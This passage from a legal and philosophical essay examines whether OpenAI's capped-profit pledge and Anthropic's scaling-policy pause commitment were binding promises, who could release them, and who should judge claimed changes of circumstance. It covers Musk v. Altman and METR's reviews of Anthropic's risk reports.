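American courts rarely adjust terms this way. The best-known exception is *Alcoa v. Essex* (1980), from a federal trial court in Pennsylvania. In 1967 the aluminum producer Alcoa signed a long-term contract to turn Essex's alumina, a refined ore, into aluminum. Part of the price followed a wholesale price index, which Alcoa had chosen with advice from the economist Alan Greenspan because it had tracked the company's costs well. After 1973, higher oil prices and new pollution rules pushed Alcoa's electricity costs far above the index, and the company stood to lose more than $60 million.

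The judge held that both sides had wrongly believed the index was suitable, and that Alcoa was also entitled to relief for impracticability and frustration. Ending the contract would have deprived Essex of the long-term supply it had bargained for, so he changed the price instead. Essex had to pay enough to give Alcoa a profit of one cent a pound, but never less than the original formula required or more than a ceiling already in the contract.

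Suppose the original formula gives a price of 36 cents a pound and the ceiling is 50 cents. If Alcoa's costs are 40 cents, Essex pays 41. If they are 60 cents, Essex pays 50 and Alcoa loses 10 cents a pound. If they fall to 30 cents, Essex pays the original 36.

The parties settled before an appeal court could rule, and few American courts have followed the decision. The finding of a mistake is doubtful, because an index that stops tracking costs six years later looks more like a failed forecast. The remedy is easier to defend because it kept the supply going and left the original price and ceiling in place wherever they still worked.

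### Whether courts should write bargains

Common-law lawyers object that courts should enforce bargains, not write them. The parties know their business better than a judge, and if they expect a judge to correct a bad price, they have less reason to negotiate a clause for that risk. Defenders of the old French rule made much the same argument. Even Sarrailhe, who called the French reform long overdue, wondered whether judges were equipped for complex business and technical questions, and noted that they might impose terms neither side had requested.

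But ending a contract also changes what the parties bargained for, often more than adapting it would. In 1978 the English Court of Appeal considered a 1929 contract in which a water company had agreed to supply a hospital at a fixed price. The judges could not raise the price. The majority instead read the contract as allowing the company to end it on reasonable notice, and Lord Denning thought it no longer bound the company because circumstances had changed. The hospital lost its whole bargain, although a higher price might have been enough.

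Lutzi argues that the English all-or-nothing remedy also makes judges reluctant to find frustration. He thinks the remedy suits the question of whether performance is possible, but not whether the agreed performance is still fair.

The objection is strongest when a judge has little to guide them in choosing new terms. German courts ask what the parties would have agreed if they had known of the risk. In the case of the 78 houses, Lord Radcliffe thought nobody could answer a question close to this one. This is a good reason to keep the adjustment small, because a small change to agreed terms requires less guesswork than a new bargain.

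The hardship rules suggest that any promisor claiming to have adapted its promise should have changed it no more than the new conditions required, and should share the resulting loss. The hospital with the rural clinic, for example, should pay some of the extra cost itself before it cuts the clinic's hours.

This standard applies to the AI labs only by analogy. Rösler notes that section 313 does not cover one-sided acts such as wills, though some German scholars disagree, and Anthropic's policy was also one-sided. The standard also applies only if some change was justified. OpenAI could already see its costs rising when it set its 2019 terms, so a German court might refuse to adjust them at all, for the same reason one refused the oil importer.

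### The 100-times cap

OpenAI adapted its promise in several respects when it created a capped-profit company in 2019. The nonprofit kept control, and investors had to accept that the mission came before their returns. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. OpenAI replaced its original freedom from any need for financial return with a limit on how much investors could receive. That was a real loss, because a company that hopes to pay its investors has to earn money.

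OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything more going to the nonprofit. If *I* is the amount invested, *k* the cap and *V* the total return on the investment, then

investor's share = min(*V*, *kI*)

nonprofit's share = max(0, *V* − *kI*)

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. To reach the cap in ten years, the investment would have to grow by about 58 percent a year.

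OpenAI called its cap on investors' returns "commensurate with the risks". If an investor has a one in 100 chance of reaching a 100-times cap and otherwise loses everything, they break even on average. With a 10-times cap, they would need a one in ten chance to break even. The 100-times cap was no higher than necessary if investors thought success very unlikely, but outsiders could not check this because OpenAI negotiated the caps with investors individually.

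OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft was not part of the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". If so, OpenAI gave up less to each new group of investors as their risk fell, which the standard recommends.

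OpenAI could have made a smaller change in 2019 by setting a lower cap from the start. It could also have limited the total it would raise on these terms to the roughly $10 billion it then thought AGI would cost, so that it would have had to justify the arrangement again before raising more. Borrowing at fixed interest would have given lenders no share of the profits, but a lab without revenue would have struggled to borrow billions.

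### Removing the cap

The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-times cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. After ten such increases, an investor could receive about $6.2 billion on a $10 million investment. This would still have been an adjustment, but each increase would have made the cap less likely to limit an investor's returns.

OpenAI went further in May 2025 and announced that it would replace the capped structure with ordinary stock. In a follow-up letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the company's explanation that the caps had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

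A high cap on returns costs investors money only if they would otherwise collect an enormous windfall. Competition makes that less likely for any one company's investors, so it would make a high cap easier to accept. OpenAI's argument is better for the later caps, which were lower and would take effect sooner. Having a different cap for each investor also made the company complicated to invest in.

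The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent in the restructured company. The table applies that percentage to the same $10 million investment, which simplifies the real exchange because the caps varied and the nonprofit's stake is in the whole company.

| Total return on $10 million | Investor's share with a 100-times cap | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% with no cap |
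|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | $130 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $260 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $780 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

In this example the nonprofit does better with shares if the investment returns less than about $1.35 billion, and worse if it returns more. The exchange protects the nonprofit if OpenAI succeeds only moderately, but the cap was meant for extraordinary success. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. The nonprofit can earn extra shares if the company grows at least tenfold, but these restore only part of what it gave up.

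OpenAI kept some freedom to make changes when it wrote in 2019 that it might update its structure "as the world changes" while remaining committed to its mission. It also described the cap as an important first step toward making sure that most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", benefited everyone. With a 26 percent stake, the nonprofit does not own most of the financial value, so OpenAI has to rely heavily on non-monetary value to meet that aim.

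The 2025 restructuring adapted OpenAI's overall arrangement, because the mission and some nonprofit control survived. But it ended the promise about profits above the cap and compensated the nonprofit for the loss. OpenAI could have made a smaller change by giving everyone ordinary shares and keeping a single high cap on the whole company's profits, with everything above it going to the nonprofit. Investors' response would have shown whether they objected to the complexity or to any cap.

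### What replaced Anthropic's pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the pause commitment with risk reports, a safety roadmap and a duty to match rivals' safeguards. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain that the reports cover released models and internal models that pose significant additional risk. Each report assesses the overall danger and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Outside experts must review a report only if it concerns a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it.

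The roadmap sets public goals, such as research into new forms of information security and central records of important AI development work. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as binding. The matching duty requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and it can match them at a similar cost.

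Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did, so it weakened only its promises about later safeguards.

Unlike a pause, however, the new measures would not stop Anthropic from training or releasing a dangerous model. A report only tells people about the danger. Williams and Freund note that a report could conclude that the risk was unacceptably high and still defend releasing the model. They expect such a report to provoke a weaker reaction than a pause would have.

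The matching duty requires Anthropic to act, but how much depends on its competitors' safeguards. If all of them have poor safeguards, the duty requires nothing of Anthropic. The old policy started from strict safeguards and a pause, although its escape clause might have let Anthropic lower those safeguards in the same situation. The matching duty is more useful when one company finds a better safeguard that others can copy cheaply.

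Anthropic's difficulties mainly concerned safeguards that it thought one company might be unable to achieve alone. It could have exempted those and kept its promise to pause if it lacked the others. It could also have limited the pause at each threshold to six months, which would have avoided the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared. In November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which suggests that Anthropic could bear a short pause, at least by then.

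Six months might be too short to build defenses against state attackers. Anthropic would also still have some of its old incentive to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. But that incentive would be weaker, because the finding would lead only to a limited pause and so harm the company less. Governments would also have time to examine the evidence before Anthropic went ahead.

Version 3 mostly hurts the public, which lost a protection while Anthropic avoided the cost of a possible long pause. Williams and Freund suggest several commitments that would have shifted some of the burden back to Anthropic. It could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals, or required its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They considered these commitments relatively cheap, so the expense of pausing does not explain why Anthropic left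 them out.

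## Who can release a promise made to the public

Under most hardship rules, a promisor who wants easier terms starts by asking the other side for them. OpenAI and Anthropic made their pledges to the public, so it is unclear whom they should have asked. The answer matters because if someone could release Anthropic from its pause commitment and did, the company would not need to prove that circumstances had changed.

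### Why the promisee holds the power

Ordinarily only the promisee can waive a promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained this by saying that the promisee gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in one particular matter (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* (Sreenivasan 2005), Hart thought that a right-holder with full control of a duty can waive it, decide whether to enforce it after a breach, and waive any compensation that the breach makes due.

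In *A Simple Theory of Promising*, Owens (2006) imagines a driver who has promised a passenger a lift home and then learns that the passenger would benefit from the walk. If the driver had only announced an intention to give the lift, he might reasonably change his mind. Because he promised, he must drive if the passenger insists, whether the passenger's reason is good or bad. Owens concludes that a promisor who reserves the right to change his mind and give a warning instead has granted the promisee no authority at all.

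Raz derived the same rule from the purpose of promises, which is to let people commit themselves to others who can then depend on them. Promises would not serve that purpose if the promisor could cancel them alone. If the promisee could not cancel them either, both people might be stuck with a plan that neither still wanted.

Margaret Gilbert holds that a promise is a joint commitment, which both sides create by openly expressing their readiness to commit themselves together. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, she argues that people acting together need one another's concurrence to leave early. A promisor likewise needs the other side's concurrence to withdraw, because the commitment belongs to both. On this theory, it is hard to find any promise in Anthropic's policy, since hardly anyone outside the company openly joined it in committing to a pause.

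Under all of these accounts, the promisor cannot release itself. Hobbes gave the reason when he wrote that "he that can bind, can release", so a person bound only to himself is not bound.

### Donors, employees and officials

A group can release an organization from a public pledge only if three conditions are met. The organization must have addressed the pledge to the group, not merely expected the group to benefit. The group must have accepted the pledge, or at least not refused it. And the group must be able to decide on a release, either itself or through someone entitled to act for it.

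Sreenivasan illustrates the first condition with a promise to your brother that you will pay your sister £100. Your brother is the promisee, although your sister gets the money. Hart denied that she has a claim of her own. Others disagree, but if benefiting from a promise were enough to give someone a claim, her child would have one too whenever she planned to spend the money on the child.

OpenAI's donors resemble the brother, because they gave money to a nonprofit that was supposed to benefit everyone else. If they alone are the promisees, they could release OpenAI without consulting the public. Rogers (1986) explained in *Contract and Third Parties* that the common law traditionally let the parties change or cancel a contract without even notifying its beneficiary, unless a trust imposed an obligation. That exception matters for a charity, because OpenAI's donors could waive what it owed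 them personally but not the duties that charity law attaches to its assets.

One donor also cannot waive the claims of the others. Musk's 2018 email about needing billions a year was advice about money, and even an explicit waiver from him would have covered only what OpenAI owed him.

Employees meet the first condition only if the company addressed the pledge to them, for example while recruiting them. Someone who took a job relying on that pledge could waive it, but staying after the company drops it is poor evidence of a waiver. People stay for the salary, or because they hope to influence the company from inside. Sreenivasan notes that workers cannot waive their right to safe working conditions, a restriction meant to protect them. A waiver that an AI company obtained from its staff would deserve similar suspicion and would not bind anyone outside the company.

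Policymakers have a plausible claim to be promisees, because Anthropic described its policy to the British government and OpenAI stated its goal to the US tax authority. An official who receives an assurance on a government's behalf could release the company from it, but only in an official capacity and only for that government. The American government's hostility to regulation is not a release, because declining to require a pause is not the same as giving Anthropic permission to break a promise to pause.

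In October 2025, two attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, which is the closest either company has come to being released from a promise to the public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Albrecht argues that a parent who makes a promise to a young child can also accept it for the child, because the parent is already responsible for the child. An attorney general is already responsible for protecting the public's interest in charitable assets, so one could plausibly also bargain over that interest. But this covers only the charity's duties under state law. No official has a comparable responsibility for Anthropic's pause commitment. Anthropic can't release itself on humanity's behalf either, because it is not humanity's guardian, and a promisor that could release itself would not be bound, as Hobbes argued.

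### Everyone affected

The wording of both pledges suggests a wider audience. OpenAI wrote of building value "for everyone", and Anthropic called its undertaking a "public commitment". The public may not have to accept a promise explicitly, or at the time it is made. Owens observes that a promisee's silence usually counts as consent, because a promise is normally a benefit. Most people never heard of either pledge, and some of those the pledges would protect are not yet born, but Hallie Liberto argues that a promisee can be absent or unspecified when the obligation begins and accept it later.

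A promise may also be owed to people who don't believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote in 2026 that he had never put the slightest trust in Anthropic's policy. Under many theories, a promise binds only if the promisee believes the promisor will keep it, but Shiffrin considers that requirement unnecessary and problematic. If she is right, Anthropic owed Yudkowsky as much as it owed people who trusted the policy.

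The public does not meet the third condition because it has no way to decide. Silence can count as accepting a promise because the promise is a benefit, but a release gives up that benefit, so the same reasoning counts against treating silence as a release. A majority vote would not be enough either. If a factory has promised each of ten neighbors that it will not run at night, nine of them cannot give it permission to wake the tenth. If it had promised a town instead, the town's council could release it. A national legislature might do the same for its own citizens, but humanity as a whole has no legislature.

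In practice, therefore, nobody could release a promise made to everyone. Some philosophers doubt that such a promise is possible. Owens discusses a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes again, whatever he says later. If the smoker later demands a packet, Owens thinks most people would find it hard to say whether selling it to him would wrong him. On Owens's theory, promises exist to give people authority, and the smoker has tried to give up the authority he would get from this one.

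Sreenivasan shows that a person can keep a right even when she has no power to waive it. A patient in a coma, for example, still has a right not to be assaulted or robbed. The public's position is closer to hers than to the smoker's. The smoker's puzzle arises because one person has wanted two opposite things, while members of the public who disagree about AI are different people. Someone who is happy to run a risk cannot accept it for a neighbor who is not. A company that has promised safety to everyone could then never obtain a release, so it would have to rely on an excuse or on the promise's own terms.

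### If nobody is the promisee

The remaining possibility is that the pledges had no promisee, in which case they might have been vows. Alida Liberman argues that some vows are resolutions that their makers cannot revoke. If the pledges were vows of this kind, Anthropic would be more tightly bound than a promisor whose promisee is willing to release it.

Anthropic's commitments might have been statements of intent rather than promises, and statements of intent create weaker duties. Owens gives the example of someone who tells a friend he expects to join a demonstration, so the friend keeps him a seat on the coach. He must be sincere and have reasonable grounds for what he says, and if he changes his mind, he must warn the friend in time to fill the seat. Anthropic gave no advance notice, although Karnofsky had pressed for the change for a year, so it had time to warn readers that the pause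 was in doubt.

Australia had asked the International Court of Justice to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests, and in 1974 French leaders announced publicly that the tests would end. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the court held that a state's public undertaking is binding if the state intends to be bound. The undertaking requires no acceptance, no reply and "nothing in the nature of a quid pro quo".

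The International Law Commission (2006) added that a state may address such a declaration to the whole international community and may not revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far those it protects have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

These rules bind only states, but they suit a published policy better than contract law does because they don't require a bargain. Anthropic has a good case on the first point, since it had kept a power to amend. Its case is much weaker on the third, because its reasons fit the treaty test poorly. The outcome might therefore depend on reliance. The Commission would also read an unclear declaration narrowly, which helps OpenAI more than Anthropic because OpenAI's pledge gave no duration, while Anthropic's described when the company would pause.

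### Policies that their authors can rewrite

Anthropic's power to amend its policy leads to a more basic objection:

1. A promise gives someone else the authority to insist on performance.
2. Anthropic's board could change the policy without the consent of anyone outside the company.
3. So nobody outside the company could insist on a pause.
4. So Anthropic never promised one.

The contract law doctrine of illusory promises supports this reasoning. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a woman guaranteed her husband's debt after the creditor said he would not collect until he wanted his money. He waited about two years, then sued her. New York's highest court ruled for her because the creditor had been free to demand payment the next day and so had promised her nothing in return.

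The doctrine helps Anthropic less than it seems to. The creditor and Zappos both lost because their own promises were empty. Courts developed the rule to decide whether each party to a bargain had committed to something, and in both cases it protected those who had received the empty promise. It does not show that someone who makes an empty promise to the public has treated the public fairly.

Premise 2 is true, although the board had to follow a procedure. The weak step is from 3 to 4. Scanlon's theory bases the duty on assurance, so a speaker may have to keep his word even if he never meant to give anyone authority. A speaker who does not want to be bound must say so at the time. Scanlon's example of a sufficient warning is "This is my present intention, but of course I may change my mind."

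Owens thinks this can be unfair to a speaker who merely forgot to give the warning. In his example, a seller tells a house buyer that he plans to build his own home on the lot next door, but years later sells the lot to someone who builds a gas station. Owens thinks the seller has not necessarily wronged the buyer if he was sincere and promised nothing. He also thinks nobody can promise by accident, so a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing it is a rehearsal has not bound himself to the bride.

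Anthropic is not much like either man, because it chose the word "commit" and had more than two years to correct readers who took the word at face value. It did warn them that the policy would change, but a warning that the terms of a promise may change does not cover dropping the promise. Anthropic also narrowed the warning by saying it expected mostly "incremental" updates. The power to amend therefore limited what Anthropic promised about the details of its safeguards, but it did not cancel the assurance that the company would pause if those safeguards were not ready.

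### What staff reportedly told people

The policy change in February 2026 led to an online argument about who had relied on the pause commitment. One critic called dropping it "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about "who promised what" and who had made plans around it. He could not recall encountering such reliance firsthand. He also wrote that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and would never have agreed that only its details would change.

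Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the Sirens. He had been asking them about what he saw as an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. By his account, most of them said that any such promise was vague, but that the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent.

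Critics also cited earlier remarks by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger answered that he had only defended the policy as clear about when Anthropic would pause, and had not claimed that it would never change. Habryka replied that the text left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea. He thought the company should have described the policy as an internal document, published for transparency, with no promise about the future. That description would have been the kind of warning Scanlon requires.

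Habryka's account is one critic's recollection of private conversations with people he did not name, but it is fairly specific, and his exception for Karnofsky makes it more credible. Karnofsky's experience is weak evidence against it, because he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025. The claim about career decisions is harder to assess, because the critic who made it named no one. The public evidence that staff gave assurances is therefore stronger than the evidence that people changed their plans because of them. Recruiting messages or emails from the time could settle both points.

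Even if Habryka's memory is accurate, the employees may have had no authority to make promises for the company. Under the International Law Commission's principles, a declaration binds a state only if it is made by someone with the power to commit that state. By the same standard, an employee's private assurance could not add commitments to Anthropic's published text. But it could show how people inside the company understood that text and what impression Anthropic should have corrected.

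If the employees spoke for the company, Habryka and others like him were promisees in the ordinary sense. Anthropic could have identified at least some of them and asked for a release before it dropped the commitment. Given his objections, Habryka probably would not have agreed.

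## Who decides whether circumstances have changed enough

If nobody can release a promisor from its promise, it needs an excuse for not keeping it, and someone has to judge whether the excuse is good. Treaty law, contract law and charity law differ on who judges and on whether the promisor may act before its claim is judged. OpenAI had to answer to two attorneys general and a federal court, while Anthropic judged for itself whether circumstances had changed enough.

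### Asking first or acting first

Articles 65 to 68 of the Vienna Convention set the procedure for leaving a treaty because of changed circumstances. A state that wants to leave must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If another party objects, the states must seek a solution by peaceful means, such as negotiation or arbitration. If they haven't found one after twelve months, any party to the dispute can start conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and makes non-binding recommendations. The state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

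This procedure guarantees other states a chance to object, but not a ruling. Courts have disagreed about whether it applies outside the Convention. In the Danube case, Hungary and Slovakia agreed that these articles broadly reflected customary law, and the International Court of Justice called Hungary's notice of termination premature. In *Racke*, the European Court of Justice held that the specific procedural steps were not part of customary law.

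A party to a contract can usually stop performing without anyone's permission, but if a court later rejects its excuse, stopping was a breach and the party owes damages. Tsavliris stopped paying for the *Sea Angel* in 2003, and the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2007 that it had been wrong to stop. Either side can reduce the uncertainty by asking a court for a declaration. The European Medicines Agency's landlord did so, and the High Court ruled before Britain left the EU.

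A charity that wants to change the purpose of assets it holds in trust has to ask a court first, and the attorney general represents the public in the case. The managers of the Buck Trust asked and lost, so the money stayed in Marin County.

| Promise | What the promisor must do first | Who decides | If the promisor acts and is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Give notice and usually wait three months | The parties, or a court if they have accepted one | It has broken the treaty |
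| Contract | Usually nothing, though some rules require notice | A court or arbitrators, usually afterward | It owes damages |
| Charitable trust's purpose | Apply to a court | The court, after hearing from the attorney general | The court can reverse the change and hold the trustees liable |
| Anthropic's policy | Get its board's approval after consulting its trust | Anthropic | The policy provides no remedy |

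Letting the promisor act without permission works tolerably well for contracts because the other side can sue, and money usually makes up for its loss. But it is unclear who, if anyone, could sue over a broken pledge to pause dangerous work, and damages would be little use after a catastrophe. Such a pledge is closer to a charitable trust, where the law requires the promisor to get permission first because the public cannot easily recover what it loses.

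### Judging one's own excuse

In 1610, the English judge Edward Coke famously argued that a party should not judge its own case. The College of Physicians in London had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practicing without its license. Coke objected that the college kept half of such fines, which made it both judge and party.

A company that judges its own excuse for breaking a promise can do harm even when it is sincere. Suppose ten companies have made pledges, and only one has a good excuse for dropping its pledge. If three of the other nine convince themselves out of self-interest that they have an excuse too, four companies will sincerely claim one, and three of them will be wrong. An outsider who hears only their claims cannot tell which one is right. The promisor also chooses what evidence to collect, so it may never look for facts that would count against its claim.

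The best arguments for letting a lab decide for itself concern speed, secrecy and expertise. A developer that has promised to publish details of its safeguards may learn that hackers are about to exploit them, and it can't wait three months for objections. The evidence for an excuse may be dangerous to publish. And few people outside the leading labs can interpret tests of the newest models.

A World Trade Organization panel considered a similar argument in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting goods in transit. Trade law lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its security during a war or other international emergency. Russia argued that it alone could judge whether the exception applied. The panel ruled that it could decide whether an emergency existed, but that Russia had wide discretion over how to respond, as long as it acted in good faith. Russia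 still won, because the panel found an emergency.

The same division would suit AI pledges. An outside reviewer could decide whether the claimed change had happened, and the developer could decide what to do about it. In an emergency, the developer could act at once and submit its reasons afterward. The need for secrecy and expertise is a reason to choose qualified reviewers and let them work confidentially, but it does not justify having no reviewer. The need for speed is not much of a justification for Anthropic either, since it had months to give notice.

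### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise and whether it had an excuse. In August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier suit, he claimed that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI had breached it by turning itself into a business.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case continued. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, explains that there was no contract or gift document, only emails. Musk had to show that he would probably win, and the judge called that question "a toss-up". But she indicated that if the donations had created a trust, fairness would favor stopping the conversion until the trial. She offered a trial that fall because of the public interest at stake, though it did not begin until the following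 spring.

OpenAI then asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial. She refused on 15 January 2026, in an order that FindLaw published as *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*. OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. The judge answered that California's highest court had ruled in 1964 that the attorney general was not the only one who could bring such lawsuits, partly because relying on one official had proved impractical. In 2005 another California court let a foundation sue over a professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. The judge also thought it did not matter that Musk had given his money through intermediary funds.

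Musk said he had given the money on two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would make its technology open source. OpenAI replied that he had given it outright for its general purposes, which would not create a trust. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to need a trial on the terms of the gift and on whether Musk had sued in time.

The order also shows that a court can obtain evidence that a company's own explanation may leave out. OpenAI has publicly attributed its change of structure to the cost of computing, and the order accepts that its founders had become worried about capital in 2017. But the lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over Brockman's private notes from that year, which suggest other motives. Brockman wanted Musk out, asked himself what would "take me to $1B", and wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

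Brockman and Altman assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. Brockman then wrote in his notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they formed a b-corp (a business with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. The notes do not disprove the explanation based on costs, since people often have several reasons for a decision. But a promisor that would have changed course anyway cannot rely on the change in circumstances, as *Classic Maritime* shows, and evidence about motive helps to settle whether it would have.

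On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust. He said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

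The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims for breach of trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed too late. She said the evidence for the jury's finding was so substantial that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the outcome substantive rather than technical, saying it meant Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. A deadline for suing does let organizations plan without fear of very old disputes. But the jury stopped at the first question on its form. Neither it nor the judge decided whether the donations had created a trust, whether its terms required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit, or whether OpenAI had broken them.

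No one ruled on the excuse either. OpenAI's lawyers had argued at the trial that the company needed to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reports. They also said that Musk's donations came without conditions. If that is right, OpenAI owed Musk no duty under a trust and did not need the argument about competition.

The case also shows that gradual change makes a dispute hard to judge. The builders of the 78 houses could not say when their contract had ended, whereas Musk had to say when OpenAI had broken its promise. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may be told that no promise has been broken yet, but may be too late after waiting for certainty. A formal notice like the one in Article 65 would help both sides by fixing the date and stating the reasons.

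Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the court would probably rule on a narrow point about timing and leave the question of breach to another trial.

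In late November 2026, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, a report from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, still described the case as a defeat for Musk. His companies and OpenAI are due back in court in Texas in March 2027, but that lawsuit is about an alleged chatbot monopoly and will not settle what OpenAI owed its donors.

### What the attorneys general could settle

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk owned a competing AI company, so OpenAI could present his claims as an attack by a rival. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had no such conflict, did not need to prove they had donated anything, and intervened before the restructuring took effect. They also secured continuing duties from OpenAI, which a court awarding damages might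 not have imposed.

Attorneys general have a weakness as judges, because they can end a negotiation without deciding what was true. California's agreement with OpenAI contains no finding that the company's costs had risen enough to justify the change, or that investors would have refused to fund the old structure. Nobody cross-examined OpenAI's witnesses in public during the review. The public learned from Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial how often the nonprofit's safety committee had asked for delays.

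Attorneys general also have reasons to settle for less than the law might give them. A lawsuit against a company with OpenAI's resources would be long and expensive, and they could lose, while a settlement guarantees some concessions now. Settling may well be best for the public, but these other reasons to settle make their approval weak evidence that OpenAI had a good excuse.

An attorney general's consent protects a charity from one possible challenger, but donors with a special interest may still sue if they file in time. Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's claims against OpenAI to trial eleven weeks after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to object to its restructuring.

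### Anthropic as its own judge

Anthropic, overseen by its own board and trust, decides when to change its safety policy and whether its models have crossed the policy's thresholds. Outsiders can review some of its evidence but cannot overrule its decisions.

Anthropic's judgments in 2026 about AI-accelerated research test this arrangement. They matter because version 3's two remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that could double the pace of AI progress.

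In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the danger from automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

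METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Anthropic published a figure showing that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. In July a METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used it to roughly estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could get done, assuming the new code was as good as the old. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that colleagues disagreed. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of AI progress as a whole, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

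Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, says the company was less confident in that rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests. The report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse.

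On 5 November METR published a fuller study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. In a separate review that month, METR said the August report had understated the acceleration.

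Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if a company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede that its August judgment had been wrong. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but does not prove it.

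The filing counts in Anthropic's favor, since a company that judged purely by self-interest might have denied that it had met the threshold. However, Anthropic made the statement just before it sold shares to the public, when a false statement to investors could have led to legal claims. The admission also had milder consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could have forced a pause, so Karnofsky had felt pressure to find that it hadn't been crossed. Version 3 reduced that pressure by reducing the consequences. This supports his view that a weaker commitment can produce more honest assessments, but those assessments protect people only if someone acts on them.

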